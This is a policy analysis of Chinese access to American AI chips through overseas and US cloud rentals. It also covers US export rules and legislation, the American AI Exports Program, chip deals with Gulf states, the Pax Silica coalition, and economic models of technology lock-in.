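Nobody publishes a total. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could increase China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* uses the same estimate and gives the amount as 670,000 H100e. If that is a 60 percent increase, China would otherwise have about 1.1 million H100e, which happens to match the estimate of its chip output for 2026. ChinaTalk's *How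 Much Compute Does China Have?* works from demand and estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, of which 670,000 would be about a quarter.

A newer estimate suggests a larger amount. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips comes from data centres in the United States. The group attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. If those chips made up the entire 13 percent, China's remote access worldwide would equal about 460,000 Blackwells, or roughly 1.6 million H100e. But the group's range for ByteDance is 10,000 to 200,000 chips, and the low end would imply a worldwide total of only about 260,000 H100e.

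Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It models one US policy that lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud firms, and another that shuts off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US advantage in computing power | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
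|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud firms | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times Chinese capacity to twelve. If American capacity is the same either way, the routes that Washington would close must supply about half of the computing power Chinese firms would otherwise have that year. Rhodium Group includes smuggled and licensed chips in those routes as well as rented ones, so rentals alone supply less than half. By 2030, the size of the advantage depends more on how many chips China makes.

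All these totals are small compared with American capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that the chips Google designed for itself total almost 4 million H100e, which is more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

### The November rule on remote access

The US government had been studying the rentals for months before it acted. In August, a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had drawn attention to the practice.

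The rule that took effect on 19 November regulates the chips rather than the cloud service. According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to firms with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. A later change of use may also require a licence, for example if an operator in Thailand imports chips for local customers and then decides to rent them to Tencent.

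"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses the same conversion, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s or about 220 B300s, which is about three racks of 72 B300s. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 45 times the threshold.

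To stop customers from staying under the limit by splitting their work among many sites, the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. Splitting work among separate operators is harder to police. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) recounts a discussion among export-control specialists who thought that a sensitive job might be divisible among about ten clusters. To catch that, regulators would have to set the threshold ten times lower, which would bring more universities and small companies under surveillance. Tencent would need about 45 unconnected sites to replace its Japanese contract this way, which would be very awkward for training a large model but less so for running a finished one.

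Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a company that plans to keep buying Nvidia chips but less so to one that already has all it needs. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so some operators may challenge them.

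According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This helps ByteDance, since recommending videos is central to TikTok. It also makes inspection harder, because chips used to rank videos can later train a language model.

### Renting inside the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

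The new rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips that stay in the country are never exported, so the government has no export licence to attach conditions to. Tang and Tran reported in February that, because of this difference, specialists thought limits on overseas data centres were "quite doable" but saw limits on American ones as legally more complex.

Chinese companies rent most of their overseas AI cloud capacity outside the United States. Carnegie researchers think the most likely reason is that US intelligence agencies can collect information more easily inside the country, Rogelberg reports. Some of the capacity ByteDance rents in the United States may also serve TikTok's US business, of which it still owns 19.9 percent, rather than its AI research. Jensen Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely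 and having them. He called remote access a feature of earlier policy, not a loophole.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau of Industry and Security explicit authority over remote use of chips, wherever they are located. The House passed it 369–22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The Senate had still not voted on the Act at the end of July, and an earlier version had stalled there in 2024. Freshfields thought the Act had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

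Passing the act would not by itself ban any rentals. The bureau would still have to write rules saying which chips, customers and uses need a licence. The two chambers also disagree about which services the law should cover. IAPS compares their texts using the standard division of cloud services into three types:

| Type of service | What the customer rents | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
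| Infrastructure | Machines that the customer programs itself | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | Machines with managed tools, for example for training models | Covered | Not covered |
| Software | A finished application, such as a chatbot | Apparently covered | Not covered |

A Chinese lab could avoid the controls in the Senate text by training its model through a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the bill. Also adding software would go much further, because it would let the government restrict foreign access to American AI models as well as chips.

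The Cloud Security Act, a weaker bill introduced on 26 June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that reports a large Chinese customer may lose that customer's business, so voluntary reporting would probably miss some of the most important cases.

### Is there still no large Chinese-owned AI cluster abroad?

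In December 2025 McGuire wrote that there was no evidence that any company headquartered in China owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Several cases from 2026 come close to contradicting this, but none clearly does.

Tencent uses a large cluster of 15,000 chips in Japan, but a Japanese company provides it. ByteDance and Tencent own the H200s they had to keep in Hong Kong, but US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If Egypt or Malaysia bought Ascend chips, the government or a local company would probably own the system.

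The most difficult case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian firms on its trade blacklist on 23 November. Megaspeed was also under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Any chips it smuggled into China would have no bearing on McGuire's statement. But if a Chinese company secretly controlled Megaspeed, and Megaspeed kept a large cluster in Southeast Asia, the statement would be wrong in substance despite the company's Singapore headquarters.

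Ownership records may settle such cases, because an importer's headquarters does not always show who controls it. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used corporate and trade data to trace the owners behind a $4.6 billion chip importer already under US scrutiny.

McGuire's statement holds on the public evidence, but the lack of a confirmed counterexample is better evidence about Chinese chips than about American ones. Huawei wants foreign customers and would have strong reason to publicise a large Ascend cluster abroad, whereas a Chinese company that owned restricted Nvidia chips would want to hide them. The statement also concerns only ownership, and Chinese firms can train models on chips they don't own.

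### Cloud spending

McGuire's seven-to-one ratio of American to Chinese spending on AI data centres dates from December 2025. Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027, because American spending would rise sharply while Chinese spending would hardly grow.

American spending rose. In February 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year, and Google's parent, Alphabet, forecast $175 billion to $185 billion. Alibaba's main commitment, made a year earlier, was 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon's 2026 budget was about eleven times Alibaba's yearly average, although it also includes warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI.

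The forecast of stagnant Chinese spending now looks wrong. Bernstein's projection implies that China will spend about $119 billion on AI in 2026 and $175 billion in 2027. American companies would have to spend nearly $1.6 trillion in 2027 for the ratio of American to Chinese spending to reach nine to one. Bernstein's figure may include spending outside the cloud companies in Goldman's comparison, such as by telecoms operators and state projects, so the two can't be combined into an exact ratio. But Amazon and Alphabet's spending plans for 2026 total only a little more than three times Bernstein's implied Chinese figure for that year. Including the other large American companies would raise the ratio, though perhaps not to nine to one.

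Capital spending also misses rented capacity. When Tencent rents chips in Japan, the Japanese provider buys the hardware and Tencent pays a fee, which normally doesn't count as capital spending. Some of the American spending in the comparison also pays for capacity that Chinese firms use. The Carnegie Endowment says that American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that much of Southeast Asia's computing power will serve Chinese customers. Rogelberg cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies will double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029. The forecast appeared after the November rule, but strict enforcement could still prevent that growth.

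### Using capacity abroad and selling it

When ByteDance trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the country gets construction work, rent and a large new demand for electricity, but its government does not become a user of Chinese AI. Malaysian ministries and banks can still run everything on Microsoft's cloud. ByteDance's capacity there should therefore not be counted as Chinese influence over Malaysia's technology, although it does strengthen ByteDance's models, which may later compete in Malaysia.

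Such rentals create commercial ties, and a data-centre owner with a seven-year contract from a Chinese company has a strong reason to oppose American rules that would end the contract. If the owner loses that tenant, it needs another, and it could then rent the chips already in the building to local customers, who would not have to wait for a new shipment. How the United States enforces the November rule may therefore affect how much computing power is available to its partners.

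A sale to a host government or business has a more direct effect. If a Saudi ministry keeps its records on Huawei's cloud, it comes to rely on Huawei's engineers, software and prices, even if the servers contain no AI chips. Ordinary cloud regions therefore matter. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent gain customers, sales staff and government contacts through them, and could add AI services once they have chips to spare.

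Alibaba could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia to serve a Malaysian bank, which would then depend on a Chinese cloud company and American hardware. The November rule would probably require a licence for a large arrangement like this, because the data centre would be supplying a company headquartered in China, whoever the final customer was. Without one, Alibaba could serve the bank from China or install Chinese chips in Malaysia, but both options would use up some of China's scarce chip supply.

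American cloud companies can also spread Chinese AI when no Chinese firm rents capacity from them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform. Anyone can download many of these models and run them on Nvidia hardware. For example, a Malaysian company could run a Chinese model on US chips in an American cloud without buying anything from Alibaba or Huawei.

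## What is the United States offering partner countries, and how fast does it deliver?

The United States offers partner countries licences to import American AI chips, help in buying complete AI systems, and a place in a coalition that protects supply chains. It can make an offer within weeks when a Chinese company is competing for the same project, as it did in Malaysia. Access to chips takes much longer. Qatar signed an economic partnership with the United States in May 2025 and reached an agreement on chip exports 18 months later. The United States took almost 16 months to name the first approved sellers under its main export programme.

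### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to set one policy on AI chips for the whole world with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No national cap |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf states | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions |
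| Bottom | Countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia | Almost none |

The exceptions mattered as much as the cap. A country in the middle tier could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. A company based there could apply for validated status, which meant accepting American standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff. Once validated, it could buy up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the cap.

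Approved cloud companies from the United States and top-tier countries could also build in middle-tier countries without using up the host's allowance. But they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one of those countries, and American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

Critics expected the ranking to cause resentment. It split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle, and put Israel and Singapore below Ireland and New Zealand. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

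The critics also predicted backfill, in which China supplies countries that the United States refuses or keeps waiting. Later cases give this argument only weak support. Huawei's 2026 bid in Egypt would have provided about 1,000 H100e, and under the Diffusion Rule Egypt could have ordered that much American computing power without a licence. A Malaysian order for 12,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 9,500 H100e, would have fitted within the national cap unless other Malaysian buyers had already used it up. The caps would have mattered most in the Gulf, where governments wanted hundreds of thousands of chips but Huawei could offer only a couple of thousand.

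The Trump administration has not replaced the rule with another worldwide system. In March 2026, news reports described a draft that would have based licensing requirements on the amount of computing power involved, but the Commerce Department withdrew it the same month. The administration has since negotiated with individual countries and added licence requirements for some, such as the five named in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

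### What the exports programme offers

Executive Order 14320 created the American AI Exports Program, which the government had renamed the American SI Exports Program by November 2026. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm, runs the program. The agency's *National SI Center* (2026) describes its new office for the program as the main gateway for these exports.

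The programme works through consortia, or groups of companies that together offer a complete AI system. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to cover all five layers of the stack, although a customer may later buy only some of them. The largest supplier in each layer must be a member, and an American company must lead the group.

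| Part of the package | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers, cloud and networking | American content of at least 51 percent by value normally satisfies the content test |
| AI models | At least 51 percent American-owned, or an open-weight model that a qualifying American firm installs and supports |
| Data tools, security and applications | No supplier from China or another "country of concern" |
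| Subcontractors and local partners | None from a country of concern |

The hardware condition may be hard to meet, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and South Korean companies make much of the memory those chips use. Under the notice, only value from manufacturing in the United States counts, including American parts, assembly and related services. Reaching 51 percent does not guarantee approval, and a package below that level can still be approved if the commerce secretary finds that it serves the national interest.

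The condition on models rules out DeepSeek and every other Chinese model, including those that anyone can download for free. A consortium could sell Malaysia the chips and cloud for its 2025 plan to adapt DeepSeek's models, but could not include the models in the package.

Foreign companies may join a consortium. In exceptional cases, one may be the main hardware supplier or provide the models, but only in a package for its own country. A French company could therefore provide the models for a system sold in France, but not for one sold in Egypt. This exception gives some governments a reason to take part, mainly those with a national AI industry.

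Commerce calls its approval "designation". American commercial diplomats present foreign governments and companies with a "menu" of designated packages, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*. A consortium may also get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of its export licences and priority when Commerce refers projects to federal lenders.

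The International Trade Administration warns that designation does not guarantee a licence, financing, diplomatic support or a customer. Consortia can ask for loans, loan guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance, but each federal agency still applies its own lending rules. A foreign ministry that chooses a designated package knows that the US government has examined the suppliers, but it still has to find out what the system will cost, who will finance it and whether the chips will get a licence.

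Applicants didn't have to name a buyer, either. That makes sense for a standing menu, but it limits how much licensing work officials can do in advance, because a licence depends on who will use the chips and where. Under the notice, officials ask applicants for preliminary information to speed up a later review.

Some packages may involve few new chips in the partner country. Salesforce, an American business software company, leads a package that runs on its existing cloud system and includes its own and other companies' models, along with Agentforce, its software for AI agents. According to Stan, Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. More sales would spread American AI applications but would not necessarily give a country its own data centre. The number of designated packages is therefore a poor guide to how much computing power the programme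 will export.

### How long the first designations took

Trump's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish the programme, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department met that deadline on the last day, but began by asking companies for comments.

| Date | Step | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14320 | 0 |
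| 21 October 2025 | Commerce launches the programme | 90 |
| 1 April 2026 | Call for proposals opens | 252 |
| 30 June 2026 | Call closes | 342 |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce names the first 33 consortia | 481 |
| 30 November 2026 | Applications open for single deals | 495 |

The longest stage, from the launch to the call for proposals, took 162 days. Companies caused some of that delay. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* show that Commerce extended the comment period in November 2025 because industry had asked for more time. The call did not come until spring, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and some confusion in the rollout.

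Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce intended to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 calendar days. On that timetable, companies that applied in April could have expected a decision in June, and those that submitted complete applications on the last day could have expected one by about 19 September. The first designations came eight weeks after the September date.

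The 33 chosen consortia have 19 lead companies, because several companies lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The lead companies include Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. The other 45 applications have not necessarily been rejected, since Commerce called the 33 the first group.

IANS also notes that selection brings government support, not an export contract. The November designations gave American diplomats something to show buyers, which they had lacked when Huawei bid in Egypt that summer.

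The new procedure for single deals may suit foreign buyers better. Since 30 November, companies have been able to form a group around one project and supply only the layers the customer wants. Egypt asked for data centres and Malaysia wants a cloud for government data, and neither began by asking for an American package from chips to applications. If Commerce applies its earlier timetable to these deals, it should decide by mid-February 2027 on any application submitted on 30 November. The companies would still need the contract, the licence and the chips.

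### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf agreements are a better test of American delivery because the buyers have money and the governments agreed on large projects at the highest level. President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. Washington later authorised far fewer chips for the Emirati and Saudi national companies than had been discussed at the time.

| Country | Plans in May 2025 | Authorised later |
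|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Reportedly up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi company G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s for G42 (November 2025) |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand chips over five years for the state-backed company Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain (November 2025) |
| Qatar | A broad economic partnership | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (November 2026) |

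G42 and Humain waited six months for permission to buy up to 70,000 chips between them. That is at most 7 percent of the million or more chips that the Emirati and Saudi deals might eventually bring. American companies in the region get separate licences. In November 2025 Microsoft said it already had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the Emirates and had received licences for another 60,400. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so by that measure the chips already in place equalled about 7,000 H100s.

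Buildings and electricity may have limited the Emirates as much as licences did. The developers of a giant AI campus in Abu Dhabi planned to open its first 200 megawatts in 2026. A current Nvidia chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 200 megawatts would be enough for about 100,000 chips. If Washington had licensed all 500,000 in the first year, the Emirates would have lacked the buildings and power to run most of them.

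Qatar's agreement came much later but covers more chips. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 will go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The announcement does not name the chips, but if they match the average Nvidia chip of 2026, the full 300,000 would provide about 1.2 million H100e, more than Huawei's entire output that year.

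The share for QAI, the Qatari company, is close to what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. At the same average, its 100,000 chips equal about 390,000 H100s through 2028, while a validated company in a middle-tier country could have bought about 320,000 by the end of 2027. Both arrangements also require strict security. The Qatar agreement sets conditions on physical access, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The main change for Qatar is that it negotiated its own terms instead of accepting an assigned tier. That may have reduced some of Qatar's resentment, but the process still wasn't quick.

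American operators will control two-thirds of the chips, which makes diversion to China less likely and gives Washington more influence over their use. A Qatari ministry could rent some of this capacity, but only as a customer of Microsoft or another American company. Partners that want computing under their own control may value QAI's 100,000 chips more than the other 200,000.

The agreement sets an upper limit but does not oblige anyone to buy or deliver the chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce values the potential exports at "tens of billions of dollars". At $40,000 each, 300,000 chips would cost $12 billion, so the department's higher figure probably includes servers and networking or assumes more expensive chips. Running all 300,000 chips would take about 600 megawatts, three times the planned size of Egypt's Nvidia data centre.

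### Pax Silica and its three documents

The State Department began Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration on 12 December. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Taiwan, the home of TSMC, attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

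Reports give different numbers of members partly because countries have signed three different documents.

| Document | Date | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 |

The first two counts come from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Opportunity Statement is about access to AI and digital infrastructure, and signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica. Germany, the Netherlands, Kazakhstan and the European Union were among ten new signatories to the original declaration at a summit in June. The Netherlands has more to offer the coalition than most members because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

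The San Francisco Declaration has the shortest list of countries. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) relays the State Department's release, which names the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Some reports suggested a larger group because officials expected more signatures soon. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) named Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission as likely to sign the following week.

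Five of the nine partners that signed on 15 November had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the Emirates are now in Pax Silica, an American coalition, with Japan and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 the Carnegie Endowment called Pax Silica a reversal of the Diffusion Rule, because it promised trusted partners access to the whole AI stack and had not yet attached licensing requirements.

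The San Francisco text commits its signatories to work together to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies include software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge whose theft could give an opponent military or economic power. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The signatories also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules and propose five working groups, on innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and security.

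These commitments are political. The declaration creates no shared list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euronews report that the European Commission described the original Pax Silica Declaration as not legally binding. Global Times has an interest in making the coalition look weak, but the American account of the November text also describes principles and proposed groups, not duties. In *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the European Commission said it had committed the EU to working with partners on AI and supply-chain security.

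The legal commitments are weak, but Washington wants loyalty. In August the State Department prepared a letter telling the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement to choose between the American coalition and China's rival framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment had observed in the spring that the Emirates were increasingly working with China on AI and that India was looking for homegrown alternatives. Governments like these can sign an American declaration and still pursue either course.

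Joining a US partnership doesn't guarantee access to advanced chips. Qatar had joined Pax Silica by January 2026 and got its chip agreement ten months later. Singapore joined a partnership on trusted supply chains by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Four days later, the new US rule required licences for advanced chips sent there, with an exception for qualifying American companies. US officials suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of smuggling, which gives Washington a reason to watch the country.

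American models can also become unavailable at short notice. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic disable access to its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, as The National (2026) reported. The same month, the State Department was inviting more countries into Pax Silica. A department representative said that protecting critical technologies was compatible with American dominance in AI. The episode gave partners choosing a full American stack a reason to keep an alternative model ready, perhaps an open-weight one running on their own machines.

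The coalition's money is also mostly at the planning stage. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The fund is not meant for buying chips, but even the full sum would buy only about 6,000 Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each.

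A separate project, the Silicon Highway, would use cryptographic records and AI risk assessments to check sensitive cargo passing through Panama. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for it. If it works, it could make chip smuggling harder and let trusted buyers receive goods faster. Applications closed in August, and Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient by 17 November.

### Limits on American supply

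Even with a licence, a partner must compete for chips with some of the world's richest companies. The million or more chips in the Emirati and Saudi plans equal about 17 percent of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Nvidia could supply them over several years, but only by giving other customers less or by making more.

Making more American AI chips depends on high-bandwidth memory as well as on TSMC. A million Blackwell chips would take 8 million stacks of this memory, and the current shortage makes it harder for manufacturers to fill extra orders quickly. The shortage hurts Huawei too, so it can delay American deliveries without making a Chinese alternative more available.

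Demand inside the United States is probably the bigger problem for partners. Qatar's 300,000 chips would cost about $6 billion a year if it bought them evenly over two years, compared with Amazon's capital budget of about $200 billion for 2026. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to supply a customer as large as Amazon first. American cloud companies can use their own place in the queue to equip data centres abroad, as the Qatar agreement allows, but they have to decide whether a chip will earn more in Qatar or Virginia.

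In November, Nvidia decided to stop selling H200s in China, which could free some TSMC capacity for other orders. But its sales there were small, and no rule reserves that capacity for partner countries.

Licensing could also slow delivery. Several departments examine applications, and the State Department helps review every licence for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. The exports programme promises designated consortia a quicker review, but if officials handle the same number of cases overall, other applicants will wait longer.

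The Bureau of Industry and Security's workload is also growing. The November rule adds applications for exports to five countries, and data centres with large Chinese customers may all apply shortly before its February deadline. The bureau must write conditions, check customers and monitor the chips it has already allowed abroad, including Qatar's. Stricter security therefore requires enough experts and inspectors, and a shortage of either would slow exports to partners that Washington already trusts.

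Local opposition can stop a project that has chips and licences. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. Large AI sites need land and electricity that residents may want for other purposes.

Construction can take longer than any of the government's reviews. The first phase of Egypt's Nvidia data centre is due to take three years. If the building and its power supply take that long, the centre would not open any sooner even if the Commerce Department approved the chips immediately.

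## Does choosing a supplier early bind a country to it?

Slow American deliveries matter less if a country that buys Chinese chips now can easily buy American ones later. The case for hurrying depends on lock-in, which can mean two things. A country may keep its supplier because switching would cost too much, and other countries may choose that supplier because many already have. For AI chips, switching is expensive just after a purchase and much less so about five years later, when the chips need replacing anyway. It stays expensive for longer if a government has built the supplier's software into its own records and services.

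### How early sales can tip a market

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a few early sales can decide a whole market. He imagined buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order, and make a permanent choice between two technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because its makers improve it by learning from users.

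A buyer who prefers technology A values it at a + r × n(A) and values technology B at b + r × n(B). Here a and b are what each technology is worth to that buyer before counting other buyers, with a larger than b. The terms n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of earlier buyers, and r is the value each of them adds. This buyer chooses B if B's lead in customers is greater than (a − b)/r. Buyers who prefer B follow the same rule in reverse. Once one technology's lead passes the threshold, every later buyer chooses it and the lead keeps growing.

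Suppose that half of the world's governments value an American AI system 10 points above a Chinese one, the other half value a Chinese system 6 points above an American one, and each customer a system already has adds 1 point to its value. If American suppliers get more than 6 customers ahead, even the governments that prefer Chinese systems buy American. Chinese suppliers need a lead of more than 10 to win over the governments that prefer American systems. From an even start, American suppliers have about a 60 percent chance of taking the whole market. If they start 3 customers ahead, their chance rises to about 80 percent.

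This is the logic behind Brad Smith's prediction that the fastest first mover would win. In the model Arthur (1989) presents in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, a government that favours one technology should support it at the outset, because a small subsidy can tip the market early but not after it has already tipped. Arthur adds that buyers' expectations about one another can strengthen the tendency to tip. A report that Malaysia had chosen Huawei could therefore win Huawei other customers even if no chips ever arrived.

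The model fits AI chips only partly. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of extra users eventually level off, or if buyers have different needs. Nvidia and Huawei also both have large home markets. Huawei's CANN software improves mainly because Chinese AI labs use it and report its faults, and an Egyptian order of 2,008 chips would add little to that. Winning Egypt's business therefore wouldn't let the United States stop CANN from improving, nor would losing it make Nvidia's software fall behind, so one early sale is less likely to decide the next.

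Arthur's buyers also purchase only once, so his model can't explain whether a country that has already bought chips will stay with their maker.

### Why a worse product may not last

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that early luck often leaves buyers with a worse product. They accept that past choices affect later ones, and that a reasonable choice can look bad in hindsight. But they think people rarely stay with a worse product when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching, because someone can make money by organising the switch.

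Liebowitz and Margolis test this on one of Arthur's examples, in which the first buyer gets 10 points from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster as more people adopt it. If each buyer considers only its own immediate gain, everyone chooses A, although a large group would be better off with B. Liebowitz and Margolis answer that B's owner can pay the first buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 buyers, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 points on these payments, while A's owner could spend only 1,450.

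Sony's two-year lead in video recorders did not protect it from a rival format that buyers preferred. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975, and VHS reached American shops in 1977. VHS tapes could record for longer, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

Nvidia and Huawei own their technologies, so either can subsidise early customers as Liebowitz and Margolis describe, and Huawei's discounts abroad are an example. But Liebowitz and Margolis's objection does not rule out the kind of lock-in that matters to American officials, who want partners to stay for any reason, including that switching is too expensive to be worth it. In a later encyclopedia entry carried by FindLaw, Liebowitz and Margolis reserve the term "lock-in" for cases in which a better option is known and switching is not expensive.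 Their objection is more useful against the fear that a weak Ascend system would keep a country from buying much better American chips for decades, and it applies equally to the hope that American sales made now would hold a country if Chinese chips became better value.

### Where the costs of switching lie

Buying accelerators ties a country to their supplier for only a few years, so the supplier has to keep winning later orders. Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. If a country doubles its computing power every year, its original chips provide only a sixteenth of the total after four years. Newer chips are also more powerful, and CSIS calculated in 2025 that about 6,400 of the chips it expected in 2027 would match 50,000 H100s.

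Software written for one company's chips can stay in use longer than the chips themselves. Programs that call Nvidia's CUDA directly need rewriting and testing before they run well on Huawei's Ascend chips, and code written for Huawei's CANN needs the same work to run well on Nvidia's. Programs written in PyTorch, a toolkit that works with both, need less of this work. DeepSeek's mixed experience with Ascend chips shows that a skilled lab can switch chips, though not always when it wants to. A ministry has fewer engineers than DeepSeek, but it has less to move if it only runs finished models with standard software. AI coding tools should make the work cheaper, although there is no good public figure for what a government would pay.

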